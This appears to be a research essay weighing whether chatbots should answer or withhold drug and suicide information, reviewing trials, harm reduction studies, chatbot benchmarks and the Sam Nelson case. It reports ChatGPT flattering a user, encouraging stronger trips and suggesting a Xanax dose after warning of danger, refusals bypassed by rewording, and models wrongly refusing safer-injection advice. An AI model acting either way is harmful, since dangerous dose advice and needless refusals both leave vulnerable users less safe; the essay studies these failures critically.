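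The main evidence in favor of brief interventions is an earlier World Health Organization trial of 731 adults in four countries. On a scale of drug-related risk that runs to 338, average scores fell from 36 to 30 with a brief intervention and from 36 to 32 without one. The intervention group improved more in Australia, Brazil and India. In the United States the control group improved more (9 points compared with 5), though that difference could be due to chance. The overall benefit was only 2 points, and Saitz doubts that it matters clinically.

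Most of these trials included few or no people seeking treatment, so they don't show that counseling is useless to someone who wants to stop. But they suggest that a chatbot won't change most people's drug use by responding to an ordinary question with a motivational conversation.

### In place of an answer

Almost nobody in these trials gave up anything to get the exercise, plan or conversation. Tumblr showed its users crisis lines before Koko's bot offered them a course. The soldiers who made plans also got crisis numbers and an appointment, and every patient in the English alcohol trial got the leaflet. The trials therefore measured the effect of getting something extra. A refusal with a prescribed alternative also withholds what the person asked for, so its overall effect depends on what that was.

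If someone asks for a way to kill themselves, withholding the answer costs them nothing that would have kept them safe, so even a modestly helpful alternative is a gain. The chatbot could begin a plan in the same reply:

> "I won't help with ways to die, but I'd like to help you get through tonight. Has anything helped on a night like this before, even a little? We can start a list with that, then add people you could contact."

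In this invented reply, the chatbot asks for the person's own answer before suggesting anything, as a clinician making a safety plan would. If the answer is "nothing," the chatbot can move on to the people and places in the next rows, and to making the room safer. It should also help the person save the list somewhere easy to find in a crisis, rather than leaving it in an old chat.

Someone who asks about safety, like the sleepless drinker with the sedative, has more to lose. Judging by the trials, a conversation about their drinking probably won't change it much, and they still wouldn't know not to take the sedative tonight.

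## Does safer-use information reduce harm?

A harm reduction worker would tell the drinker who can't sleep not to mix alcohol with sleep aids. Harm reduction rests on the idea that people who will take a risk anyway are safer if they are informed than if they are refused help. There is good evidence that programs built on this idea reduce infections, and they probably reduce deaths too. But most of these programs also give people supplies or have a trained person present, and a chatbot can do neither. It is much less certain how much of the benefit comes from the information.

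### Syringes, naloxone and staff

Syringe services give sterile equipment to people who inject drugs, usually with advice on injecting more safely. Aspinall and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 12 studies found that HIV transmission was about a third lower among people who used these services (effect size 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.01). In the better-designed studies it was 58% lower (0.42, 0.22 to 0.81). The studies were observational, but the bias may well make the services look less effective than they are, because people who inject most often have the most reason to visit. The evidence on hepatitis C, which spreads more easily, is weaker. Platt and colleagues' 2017 Cochrane review estimated a risk ratio of 0.79 (0.39 to 1.61) for people with good access to syringes.

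Overdose education programs teach drug users, their friends and their families to recognize an opioid overdose, call for help and give naloxone. Walley and colleagues (2013) followed 19 Massachusetts communities as these programs spread at different speeds. Compared with years without a program, opioid overdose deaths were 27% lower where programs had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 residents, and 46% lower where they had trained more. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* also stresses this link between more training and fewer deaths, which a general fall in deaths across the state would not easily explain. Communities that trained more people may also have taken other steps that reduced deaths.

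Another Massachusetts study, *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, was mainly about supply and covered all 351 municipalities in the state. A standing order lets pharmacies dispense naloxone without an individual prescription. Opioid death rates fell over time in places where pharmacies began doing this, compared with places where they didn't.

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they have brought with them while staff watch for overdoses. Marshall and colleagues (2011) compared overdose deaths in Vancouver before and after Insite, North America's first legal site, opened in 2003. Within 500 meters of the site, the death rate fell by 35%, from 254 to 165 per 100,000 person-years. In the rest of the city it fell by 9%. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of reviews,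 rates the certainty of the evidence on these sites as low or very low, and the Vancouver figures come from a single observational study. The review also reports that deaths near the Sydney site dropped from four a month to one, but that site opened in 2001, just as Australia was running short of heroin, which probably explains much of the drop.

Nobody had died of an opioid overdose inside either site, but the staff there can give oxygen and naloxone within seconds. A chatbot can't give either, and it can't tell whether someone who stops typing has stopped breathing.

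### How much does the information add?

Some kits from the naloxone programs end up with people who never had the training, which helps separate the effect of the training from that of the kit. *Overdose rescues by trained and untrained participants and change in opioid use* compared trained and untrained rescuers in Massachusetts and found few differences in how they responded to an overdose. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the medicine, although untrained rescuers may have learned the basics from a friend who took the course.

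In *Opioid Education and Nasal Naloxone Rescue Kits in the Emergency Department*, Dwyer, Walley and colleagues (2015) more directly compared emergency patients who got only overdose education with those who also got a naloxone kit. They detected no significant differences in opioid use, overdoses or responses to other people's overdoses, but only 51 people completed the survey, so the study could have missed even a large difference. People who can recognize an overdose also still need naloxone to reverse it.

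In a more rigorous test of education, Garfein and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 854 young people who injected drugs in five American cities to a six-session peer-education course in safer injecting or to video discussions of equal length. Six months later, risky injecting had fallen 29% more in the education group, but that group did not have clearly fewer hepatitis C infections (relative risk 1.15, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.82). This may be because even occasional sharing of equipment is enough to spread the virus.

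Drug checking comes closest to a pure information service, because a test strip doesn't change the drug. Peiper and colleagues (2019) surveyed 125 people who had received fentanyl test strips from a syringe program in North Carolina, and 43% reported changing how they used drugs. Those whose drugs had tested positive had about five times the odds of reporting a change. At Insite, Karamouzian and colleagues (2018) found that clients who planned to take less after a check had lower odds of overdosing (odds ratio 0.41). These clients may have been more careful to begin with, and nurses were on site. Still, this is reasonable evidence that many people who use drugs act on a specific warning.

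These people changed their behavior after a warning about the specific drug they had. A chatbot can say that counterfeit pills often contain fentanyl, but not whether a particular pill does. The case for chatbot warnings is stronger when the relevant fact is general. Combining alcohol with a sedative slows anyone's breathing, so a chatbot can warn a drinker who can't sleep without a lab test.

### Sex education as a test of withholding

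Sex education in schools is the closest thing to an experiment on withholding information. Abstinence-only programs teach teenagers to wait to have sex and say little about contraception, though they sometimes mention that it can fail. Comprehensive programs usually recommend waiting too, but also explain how to prevent pregnancy and infection.

In 2007, Trenholm and colleagues reported a randomized trial of four abstinence programs funded by the American government, with 2,057 young people. Four to six years after the trial began, about half of both the program group and the control group had never had sex. Among the rest, the two groups had first had sex at about the same age and had similar numbers of partners. Teenagers in the programs were also no less likely to use condoms, although some critics had feared they would be.

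Chin and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of 66 comprehensive programs found better results. Teenagers who took part were less likely to be sexually active (odds ratio 0.84), to have unprotected sex (0.70) or to get a sexually transmitted infection (0.65). The odds ratio for pregnancy was 0.88, but its confidence interval included no effect.

Stricter tests of whether information improves health outcomes have been disappointing. Mason-Jones and colleagues' 2016 Cochrane review combined eight large randomized trials of school sexual-health programs, most of them in Africa, with 55,157 participants. Education alone had no demonstrable effect on HIV, herpes, syphilis or pregnancy. A lesson is of limited use to a girl whose partner refuses condoms or who can't reach a clinic, so the problem may again be that the information came without other support.

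One trial also complicates the case against abstinence education. Jemmott and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 662 Black American students, aged about 12, to various programs. Two years later, 33.5% of those who had taken an eight-hour abstinence course had started having sex, compared with 48.5% of the control group. The course didn't moralize or disparage condoms, and it encouraged students to wait until they were ready, not until marriage. The trial suggests that advice to wait can work with children who mostly haven't had sex, but it is a poor guide to answering someone who asks a chatbot about emergency contraception the morning after.

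### Does information encourage the behavior?

Several studies give little support to the common objection that explaining how to do something more safely makes people likelier to do it. In the sex education research, teenagers who learned about contraception were, if anything, less sexually active. The Massachusetts study of overdose rescuers found no clear evidence that participants used more heroin. *Safe Supply at Insite, North America's First Supervised Consumption Site*, a case report by supporters of the approach, reports that Insite's evaluations found no increase in drug use or crime. An earlier account, *Estimated Drug Overdose Deaths Averted by North America's First Medically-Supervised Safer Injection*, reports less syringe sharing and more people entering treatment.

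Some economists disagree. Doleac and Mukherjee compared American states before and after they widened access to naloxone, and found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts but no overall fall in deaths. Packham (2022) found that new syringe programs cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but seemed to increase opioid deaths. Both results are open to doubt, because fentanyl was spreading across the country at different speeds in the same years and places often adopt such measures in response to rising overdoses. Rees and colleagues, using similar data, found that naloxone laws reduced deaths by about a tenth. The economists also studied medicine and equipment rather than information, and a rescue kit can make an overdose seem survivable in a way that a frank warning doesn't.

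Even if information tempts some people, it can still reduce harm overall. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a drug, and 800 of them would take it whatever the reply. A good answer lowers each user's risk by a fraction *e*, but tips *t* extra people into using. The answer does more good than harm as long as:

800 × *e* > *t* × (1 − *e*)

If the answer cuts the risk by 20%, the harm cancels the benefit only if the answer tempts all 200 of the others to take the drug. If it cuts the risk by only 5%, tempting 42 of them is enough. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the argument depends on the answer being right and on most of the people asking having already decided to take the drug. That is more likely when the question is about tonight's dose than when it is about what ketamine feels like. A wrong answer that raises the risk does harm even if it tempts nobody.

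### How accurate are chatbots about drugs?

In *HRIPBench*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions drawn from harm reduction websites. About three-quarters were yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. The rest were about a quantity, such as a dose or a duration, or the risk of combining two drugs.

No model answered more than 90% of the yes-or-no questions correctly from memory. Most of the mistakes were overcautious. GPT-4.1, for example, wrongly answered "no" to 22% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", but wrongly answered "yes" to about 3% of the others. People who catch a chatbot exaggerating a danger may ignore its warnings about real ones.

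The models did much worse on quantities, and their accuracy was often below 60% even when Wang and colleagues allowed a margin of error. They usually overestimated the risk of combinations, but some of the exceptions were alarming. For example, o4-mini rated opioids with ketamine as low risk "under careful medical supervision", which people asking a chatbot this question are unlikely to have. The reference source lists the mixture as dangerous because a person who passes out may choke on their own vomit.

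Letting the models look things up raised most of their scores, with the best ones reaching 95% on the yes-or-no questions. It also eliminated the severe underestimates for combinations, though milder ones became more common. But the models were searching the same sources that had supplied the reference answers. Those answers are also open to dispute. In the paper's main example of a risky dose, the source gave only a minimum for the effect, and the model's figure was above that minimum, as the source's wording required.

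These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and today's are probably more accurate. The benchmark also required each model to answer in a fixed format, so its results can't show how often an ordinary user would get a refusal.

A smaller Australian test shows that refusals can leave people without safer-injection advice. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 12 questions about wheel filters, which remove particles and bacteria from crushed tablets before injection, and scored the replies against advice from harm reduction services. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87% of the points and GPT-4o got 77%. A version of DeepSeek R1 got 22% and Llama 4 got 18%, largely because they withheld information. Both simply refused when asked how to use a filter.

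DeepSeek also called filters "unreliable and unsafe". The opposite is true, and the model's misplaced caution could lead someone to inject without one. GPT-4o tried to help but also made a mistake, recommending a syringe too small for many tablets. Choo and colleagues ran the test in July 2025 and knew which chatbot they were scoring.

Gemini and GPT-4o could also name local services in two regional towns. This may be the most useful part of their replies, because services can provide the filters and staff that information alone can't. DeepSeek sent the Australians to American websites.

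A more specialized chatbot might avoid some of these errors. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans* describes Drugbot, which the British charity Cranstoun developed with a digital health company. Drugbot doesn't recommend medication, and it directs users to human help if they mention a wound, signs of overdose or injecting for the first time. But it is unknown whether any such tool reduces harm. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reports no known study, as of April 2026, evaluating language models as dedicated harm reduction tools in addiction care.

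### Training a model to give part of an answer

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 to make models more useful on risky subjects without making them more dangerous. The older method trained a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, which made it sensitive to phrasing. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 the same technical question about igniting fireworks in two ways. It answered the neutral version in full but gave only a refusal to the blunter one.

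The new method evaluates the reply instead. In the first stage, the model is trained on examples of full answers, general answers without operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and alternatives. In the second, its reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. In an invented example, a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the partial answer. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

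OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and 10 when it was malicious. Those two models differ in many ways, so a second comparison, between models that differed only in safety training, is more informative. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Models trained on safe completions also tended to make less serious mistakes.

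On the four-point automatic helpfulness scale, a bare decline scores 1 by definition and general safety education scores 2. The largest gain, just over one point on malicious prompts, could therefore mean little more than that the model stopped giving bare declines. The prompts covered illicit activity, erotic content, hate and private data, with no separate results for drug safety and none for self-harm.

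The method is also harder to apply to drugs. With explosives, a model can discuss general safety and leave out the numbers, because the numbers are what make the information dangerous. With drugs, the number that lets someone take a dose may also keep them from taking too much. A partial answer works well when the safe advice is "don't", as it is for alcohol and sedatives, but less well for someone who will certainly take something and wants to know how much is too much. Because models did so badly on quantities, it may still be better to withhold the figure and point to a drug service, at least until someone shows that newer models get quantities right.

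Some later research tries to improve refusals rather than replace them with answers. When a model is already declining a request, *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers it toward giving an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Sam Nelson

The death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student from California, is the best-known case against letting chatbots discuss drugs. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is based on 18 months of his chat logs, which his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the newspaper.

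In November 2023, a user asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects, would get him high. He said he wanted to avoid an overdose and couldn't find much information online. ChatGPT said it could not give guidance on using substances and told him to see a health care professional. He typed, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

By 2025, ChatGPT was answering his questions. In February, he asked whether he could combine cannabis with a high dose of Xanax, a sedative. ChatGPT warned him that it wasn't safe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it suggested a type of cannabis and a limit for the Xanax. In other chats, it encouraged him to take more cough syrup for stronger hallucinations, recommended accompanying music and praised his "harm reduction instincts".

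On May 17, someone using his account, apparently a friend, told ChatGPT that he had taken a huge amount of Xanax. ChatGPT rightly said that his life was in danger and urged him to get help. But the conversation went on for ten hours, and the advice got worse. When he asked about blurred vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system but told him the symptom was probably temporary.

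Just after midnight on May 31, he asked ChatGPT whether Xanax would relieve the nausea he felt after taking a large amount of kratom. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants, such as alcohol. It then suggested a dose anyway and offered more help if he still felt sick in an hour. His mother found him dead that afternoon, probably because the alcohol, Xanax and kratom had stopped his breathing.

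His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to CBS News, the suit alleges that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom with Xanax. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers says that ChatGPT did not give "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal." The logs quoted by SFGATE do contain warnings of danger, including one about alcohol, so the lawyer's claim is true only if calling something "dangerous" doesn't count as warning that it could be fatal. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. No court has yet decided what caused his death.

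The warning was badly flawed. It told him to avoid Xanax if he had taken another depressant, but he had just said he had taken kratom, which is a depressant. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist who reviewed the exchange for SFGATE, said he would never recommend any dose of a drug like Xanax to someone using kratom. Giving a dose limit implied that someone had worked out a safe amount.

Much of what a harm reduction worker would do was also missing. The worker would ask what else he had taken, rather than leave a possibly drunk teenager to apply the exception himself. They would also ask whether anyone was with him and explain which symptoms meant he should call an ambulance. After the emergency two weeks earlier, they would treat another question about the same two drugs as a sign that he was in serious trouble. Harm reduction doesn't require people to stop using drugs, but a worker wouldn't cheer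 him on or help him plan a stronger trip.

A sound reply to his last question might have been:

> "Don't take the Xanax. Kratom and Xanax can both slow your breathing, and alcohol makes that much worse. Have you had anything else tonight? Please wake someone in the house now and ask them to stay with you. If you get very sleepy or confused, or your breathing slows, they should call 911 immediately."

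This invented reply is a partial answer that contains no dose, and a model following OpenAI's safe-completion rules could give it. It might not have saved him, because he may already have been drinking when he asked, and he didn't always follow the warnings he got. A bare decline would at least have withheld the dose, but it wouldn't have warned him.

Supporters of harm reduction can fairly say that ChatGPT wasn't practicing it. But the effect of allowing answers about drugs depends on what the model actually tells people, including users it has flattered for months. Nelson's lawyers identify the model as GPT-4o, which scored 77% in the Australian test. That test used accounts with no history and included no follow-up questions. By the time Nelson died, ChatGPT's memory of his earlier conversations was full, and he had learned that changing a word or two could get him a dosage instead of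 a warning.

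## When does withholding an answer protect people?

A warning about drugs protects people because most of those who ask want to survive. Someone who asks a chatbot how to die could use the same facts to kill themselves, which makes suicide the strongest case for refusal. Withholding a method takes away nothing that would have kept the person safe, so even a small chance that refusing protects them is enough to justify it.

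The case for withholding an answer draws on research into how news of suicide leads to more suicides, and into what happens when a means of suicide becomes harder to get. Researchers in these fields have not tested chatbots, and they do not recommend silence.

### Imitation

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that counted suicides before and after news reports. In 14 studies of celebrity suicides, suicides in the general population rose by 13% over the following weeks (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the news reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, 11 studies).

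The 30% figure is more relevant to chatbots, but it covers only suicides by the method in the news. Suppose a country has 1,000 suicides a month, 200 of them by that method. A 30% rise would add 60 deaths by that method, and a 13% rise in all suicides would add 130. More than half of the extra deaths would then involve other methods, so people must also be responding to something else, such as a sense of kinship with the celebrity. If the method normally accounted for 500 of the deaths, a 30% rise would add 150. That is more than the total increase of 130, so some people must have switched from another method. The studies can't show how many people died because of the detail about the method.

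These studies are observational, and the meta-analysis found signs that journals had favored striking results. It also found no link between suicides and the general volume of reporting on suicide (rate ratio 1.002 for each extra article, 0.997 to 1.008). This suggests that the subject isn't dangerous in itself, but only five studies looked at this link, mostly over a day or so.

Careful reporting doesn't entirely remove the danger. According to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, suicides rose by about 10% in the United States, Canada and Australia after a famous actor's death, even though Canada and Australia had worked successfully with journalists to improve coverage. A chatbot's answer usually involves no celebrity, which should make it less harmful than such news. But it goes to a person who asked for it, while most readers of a news story are not suicidal.

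### Stories of coping

Media coverage may also prevent suicides. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of other options. They analyzed 497 articles from Austrian newspapers and compared suicides in each paper's main area during the week after publication with those in an earlier week. Suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but coped in some other way. The correlation was weak (*r* = −.11), and the researchers tested dozens of features, so the result was promising but did not yet prove that such articles prevent suicides.

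Some of their other results fit the usual advice less well. The 107 articles with step-by-step descriptions of a method had no clear link with later suicides. Articles with contact details for a support service were followed by slightly more suicides, though the link was no longer significant after adjustment for other features. The researchers noticed that newspapers often mixed expert advice with alarming talk of an "epidemic," which might explain the result. If so, adding contact details for support doesn't make a harmful text safe.

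Randomized trials provide better evidence that these stories help. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled six trials with 633 people who were somewhat vulnerable to suicide. Those who read or watched a story of recovery had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterward than those who got unrelated material (a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). The trials followed people for four weeks at most. Four of them also measured attitudes toward seeking help and found no clear effect.

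Even very short stories may help. Arendt, Till and colleagues (2025), in *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*, showed Austrian adults ten posts, either by a fictitious influencer who had survived a suicide attempt or about boy scouts. The influencer's posts reduced suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had more of them at the start, and increased the intention to seek help. But only 354 of the 1,025 people who opened the invitation page finished the study, and most were probably not in crisis. *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation* (2019) found that people with a recent suicide attempt appeared to benefit from a printed story of coping.

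The evidence on deaths comes mainly from a study of a song's effects. In 2017, the American rapper Logic released a song about a suicidal caller who gets through his crisis, named after the national crisis line's phone number. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic’s hip hop song “1-800-273-8255”*, studied the 34 days when the song got the most attention. In that period, the line received 9,915 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 10.1%).

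The increase in calls is convincing, but the fall in suicides is less so. The fall was not statistically significant for any of the three main events alone, such as the song's release, or when the researchers also included two smaller bursts of attention. If the extra calls explained the whole fall, the line would have prevented one death for every 40 extra calls, which seems implausibly high. The song may have helped people in other ways, such as by encouraging them to talk to their families, or part of the fall may be due to chance.

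A French song about suicidal thoughts may have done harm when the singer Stromae performed it on the evening news in January 2022. The broadcast included neither a message of hope nor a helpline number. *The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae's song L'enfer* (Notredame, Saint-Dizier and colleagues, 2025) found no increase in calls to the national helpline. But six days after the broadcast, hospital admissions for suicide attempts among women aged 20 to 24 rose from about 15 to 17 a day. Admissions did not change in the other young age groups or in the population as a whole, so this rise too could be chance. Still, the two songs suggest that speaking frankly about suicidal thoughts is safer when the listener also hears how someone got through them.

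### Delay and difficulty

Means restriction, which makes a method of suicide harder to get or less deadly, can save lives because the most dangerous period is often short. In a 2009 study, Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had acted within ten minutes of first thinking of it that day. Many had probably thought of suicide before, and people who die may plan for longer. Still, an hour's delay could outlast many of these crises.

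Most people who survive self-harm don't later die by suicide. Owens and colleagues' 2002 review of people who had harmed themselves found that up to 2% had died by suicide after a year, and somewhat more than 5% after nine years. This is far above the ordinary risk, but it means that preventing a suicide usually does more than delay it. A person who can't use their chosen method may also turn to one they are more likely to survive.

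The best-known example is British domestic gas, which was poisonous until suppliers gradually replaced it in the 1960s and 1970s. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for about 2,300 of the deaths in 1963, more than 40%, and for almost none by 1975. The total fell by about 2,000, so deaths by all other methods rose by only about 300. Even if every one of those 300 people would otherwise have used gas, substitution offset only about an eighth of the fall in gas deaths. Other changes over those twelve years may have raised or lowered the number of suicides, but few people seem to have switched to another method.

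The results of selling painkillers in smaller packs are less clear. Britain limited pack sizes for paracetamol, a common painkiller, in 1998. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) reports that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell from an average of 212 a year to 154. But *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) compared this fall with trends in other poisonings and suicides, and found little evidence that the law caused it. Hawton and colleagues' 2013 study, which covered eleven years after the change, estimated 43% fewer deaths than the earlier trend predicted, or about 765 fewer in total.

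The two studies differ mainly on what would have happened without the law. Scotland got the same law but did not see the same benefits, according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*. The law probably saved some lives in England and Wales, though the evidence is much weaker than for gas. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a 2026 Australian study, supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses but questions whether they stop people from poisoning themselves again. It recommends care after the first episode to prevent that.

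### When the information is available elsewhere

A serious objection to treating information like a physical means of suicide is that a fact one chatbot withholds is still on the internet, whereas the poisonous gas eventually disappeared from every home. The objection isn't decisive, because a partial obstacle can work if it takes enough effort to get around. Smaller packs of painkillers may have prevented deaths even though people could buy more in the next shop.

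A refusal may be easy to get around. Rewording a question takes seconds, far less effort than going out to buy more pills. If the chatbot answers the reworded question, its refusal has hardly delayed anyone. Many suicidal people also already know of a method, and for them the obstacle that matters is physical distance from whatever they might use.

Little research examines withholding information itself. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviews early findings that suicides fell when newspapers stopped publishing. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found that journalists described methods less often after the introduction of guidelines against doing so. Only three studies checked whether suicides also fell, and their combined estimate was a 3% reduction, with a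 confidence interval from a 16% reduction to an 11% increase. The largest reduction was in Austria, and it was clearest in regions where the media had worked closely with the guidelines' writers.

Newspapers also show information to people who weren't looking for it, unlike a chatbot answering a user's question. The 2026 *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* describes a review of 46 studies that found mixed links between internet use and self-harm. Links to harm were most common with heavy or addictive use and with exposure to content about suicide or self-harm. But people who already feel worse are more likely to look for such content, so these links don't show how much harm the content causes.

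Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also fit an answer to the person's circumstances, respond to follow-up questions and help solve whatever problem is stopping them. The fact that vague information is already online is therefore a poor reason to give a precise, personal answer.

Suppose 1,000 suicidal people ask a chatbot for a method, and 900 of them would find equally useful details elsewhere the same night. A refusal could still protect the other 100, and any of the 900 for whom the delay was enough to prevent an attempt. Unless refused users end up with more dangerous sources, the refusal does them almost no harm. Withholding a fact probably saves fewer lives than removing a means of suicide, but it is still the right choice for details that would make an attempt easier.

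### Asking about suicide

Some people worry that mentioning suicide could give someone the idea. In a 2015 survey described in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of research ethics committee members were concerned that studies of suicide might increase participants' risk. A developer with the same fear might train a chatbot to avoid the word.

Two reviews found no support for the fear that asking people about suicide makes them suicidal. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) examined 13 studies of adults and adolescents, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among participants asked about suicide. DeCou and Schumann (2018) pooled results from 13 articles and found no significant harmful effect. The reviews can't rule out harm to an occasional individual, and the participants mostly answered questions from researchers or clinicians, not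 chatbots, but the findings give no reason for a chatbot to avoid asking about suicide.

Some people dislike the question. In *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions*, a minority of the women interviewed in India felt that it could cause distress around the time of a birth, while others thought it was important to ask. Discomfort is a drawback of asking, but it is different from becoming suicidal.

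A chatbot may miss suicidal thoughts if it doesn't ask about them. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a 2026 study of software that estimates people's need for support from what they write, found that the software tended to miss suicidal thoughts unless the researchers had explicitly asked about them. According to the study, people often don't volunteer such thoughts because of the stigma. Chatbots that try to infer risk from tone alone will probably have the same problem.

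The wording of a question about suicidal thoughts affects the answer. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) analyzed recordings of British appointments. Three-quarters of the questions about suicidal thoughts were worded to invite a "no," as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?", and patients were more likely to deny such thoughts when asked this way. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* recommends exploring the subject gradually and sympathetically rather than interrogating patients with yes-or-no questions. A chatbot could ask, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" and follow a "yes" with "What have they been like today?"

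### From guidelines to a reply

Safe messaging guidelines advise journalists on how to write about suicide, so they clearly allow discussion of it. The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention published the current international version in 2023. Scotti Requena and colleagues list its 14 recommendations. Some, such as those on headlines and photographs, have little relevance to a chat, but others can easily be adapted.

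| Advice to journalists | What it could mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Leave out the method and the place | Withhold methods, amounts, places and any comparison between them |
| Don't present suicide as a solution | Acknowledge the person's pain without agreeing that death would solve the problem |
| Don't blame a single cause | Don't treat a breakup or a debt as a sufficient explanation |
| Leave out the details of suicide notes | Don't write or improve a farewell note |
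| Say where to find help | Suggest a service that suits the person, and say what happens when they contact it |
| Report how people have coped | Share a real person's account of getting through a crisis |

When applying the last row, a chatbot must not invent a suicidal crisis that it survived. It could instead link to a published account, or ask how the person got through an earlier bad night. Recovery stories may not suit everyone. In *The STORY MINE Digital Recovery Narrative Intervention for Personal Recovery*, a small 2026 pilot trial in general mental health care, people who got recovery stories did slightly worse on several measures, largely because two of them had a crisis during the study. The chatbot should therefore offer a story but not insist on it.

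The guidelines don't cover questions, since a newspaper can't ask its readers anything. A chatbot can, and this is its main advantage over an article. For a reply to someone who may be suicidal, the evidence supports a simple rule:

- Withhold anything that would make an attempt easier, however the person words the request.
- Ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide. If they are, ask whether they have anything nearby that they might use, and whether someone could take it away for now.
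- Say why the detail is missing, without blame, and keep talking about everything else.

Asking what the person has nearby applies means restriction more directly than refusing to answer does, because moving something out of the house creates a physical obstacle regardless of what the person has already read online. The chatbot should let the person name the item and not suggest possibilities.

### A novelist's question

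Suppose a user writes that they are working on a novel in which the narrator's sister kills herself. They want to know which method she would choose and exactly what would happen. The user may be a novelist, a suicidal person with a cover story, or a novelist who is also suicidal. A chatbot following the rule might reply:

> "I leave out methods for everyone, because the details can put some people at risk. I can help with the rest of the scene, such as what her brother noticed that week and misread, or how the family talks about her a year later. People sometimes ask about this for a book and for themselves at the same time. Are you having any thoughts of suicide?"

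With this invented reply, the chatbot doesn't have to guess who is asking. If the user says no, the chatbot should believe them and start on the scene, without bringing up a hotline in every message. If the user was lying, they still don't have the method. If they say yes, the chatbot can respond to that first and leave the novel for later.

The chatbot also has to consider the novel's readers, which some models fail to do when they write troubling fiction about suicide. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015) found that a film ending in suicide increased suicidal tendencies in more vulnerable viewers, particularly those who identified with the character who died. The chatbot could mention this once and suggest keeping the death off the page. It shouldn't insist on a hopeful ending, since novelists may have good reasons to write about a death that nobody prevented.

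The chatbot can treat a researcher's request similarly. It can explain study designs, national trends and prevention policies, and direct the researcher to official statistics, while leaving out which methods are most likely to kill. A toxicologist who needs that information can get it from colleagues and professional databases, though the refusal might delay them by an afternoon.

Withholding too little could do much more harm than withholding too much. In an American survey cited in Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis, 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Suppose 100,000 people ask for a suicide method to use in a novel, and 4% of them are at risk. The true share is probably higher among people who ask this. If a detailed answer led to the death of 1 in 2,000 of those 4,000 people, two would die. The other 96,000 would get a more precise paragraph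 for their novels, though most of them could do without it.

Withholding too much can also do harm. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the novel at all, the writers lose help with a serious subject, and nobody asks the 4,000 how they are. If that question and the conversation after it would have saved 1 in 2,000 of them, the refusal also leads to two deaths. Nobody knows either rate, and the real ones may differ widely. But a developer who counts only the deaths that an answer might cause will choose to refuse even when refusing leads to more deaths.

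## Do refused users turn to worse sources?

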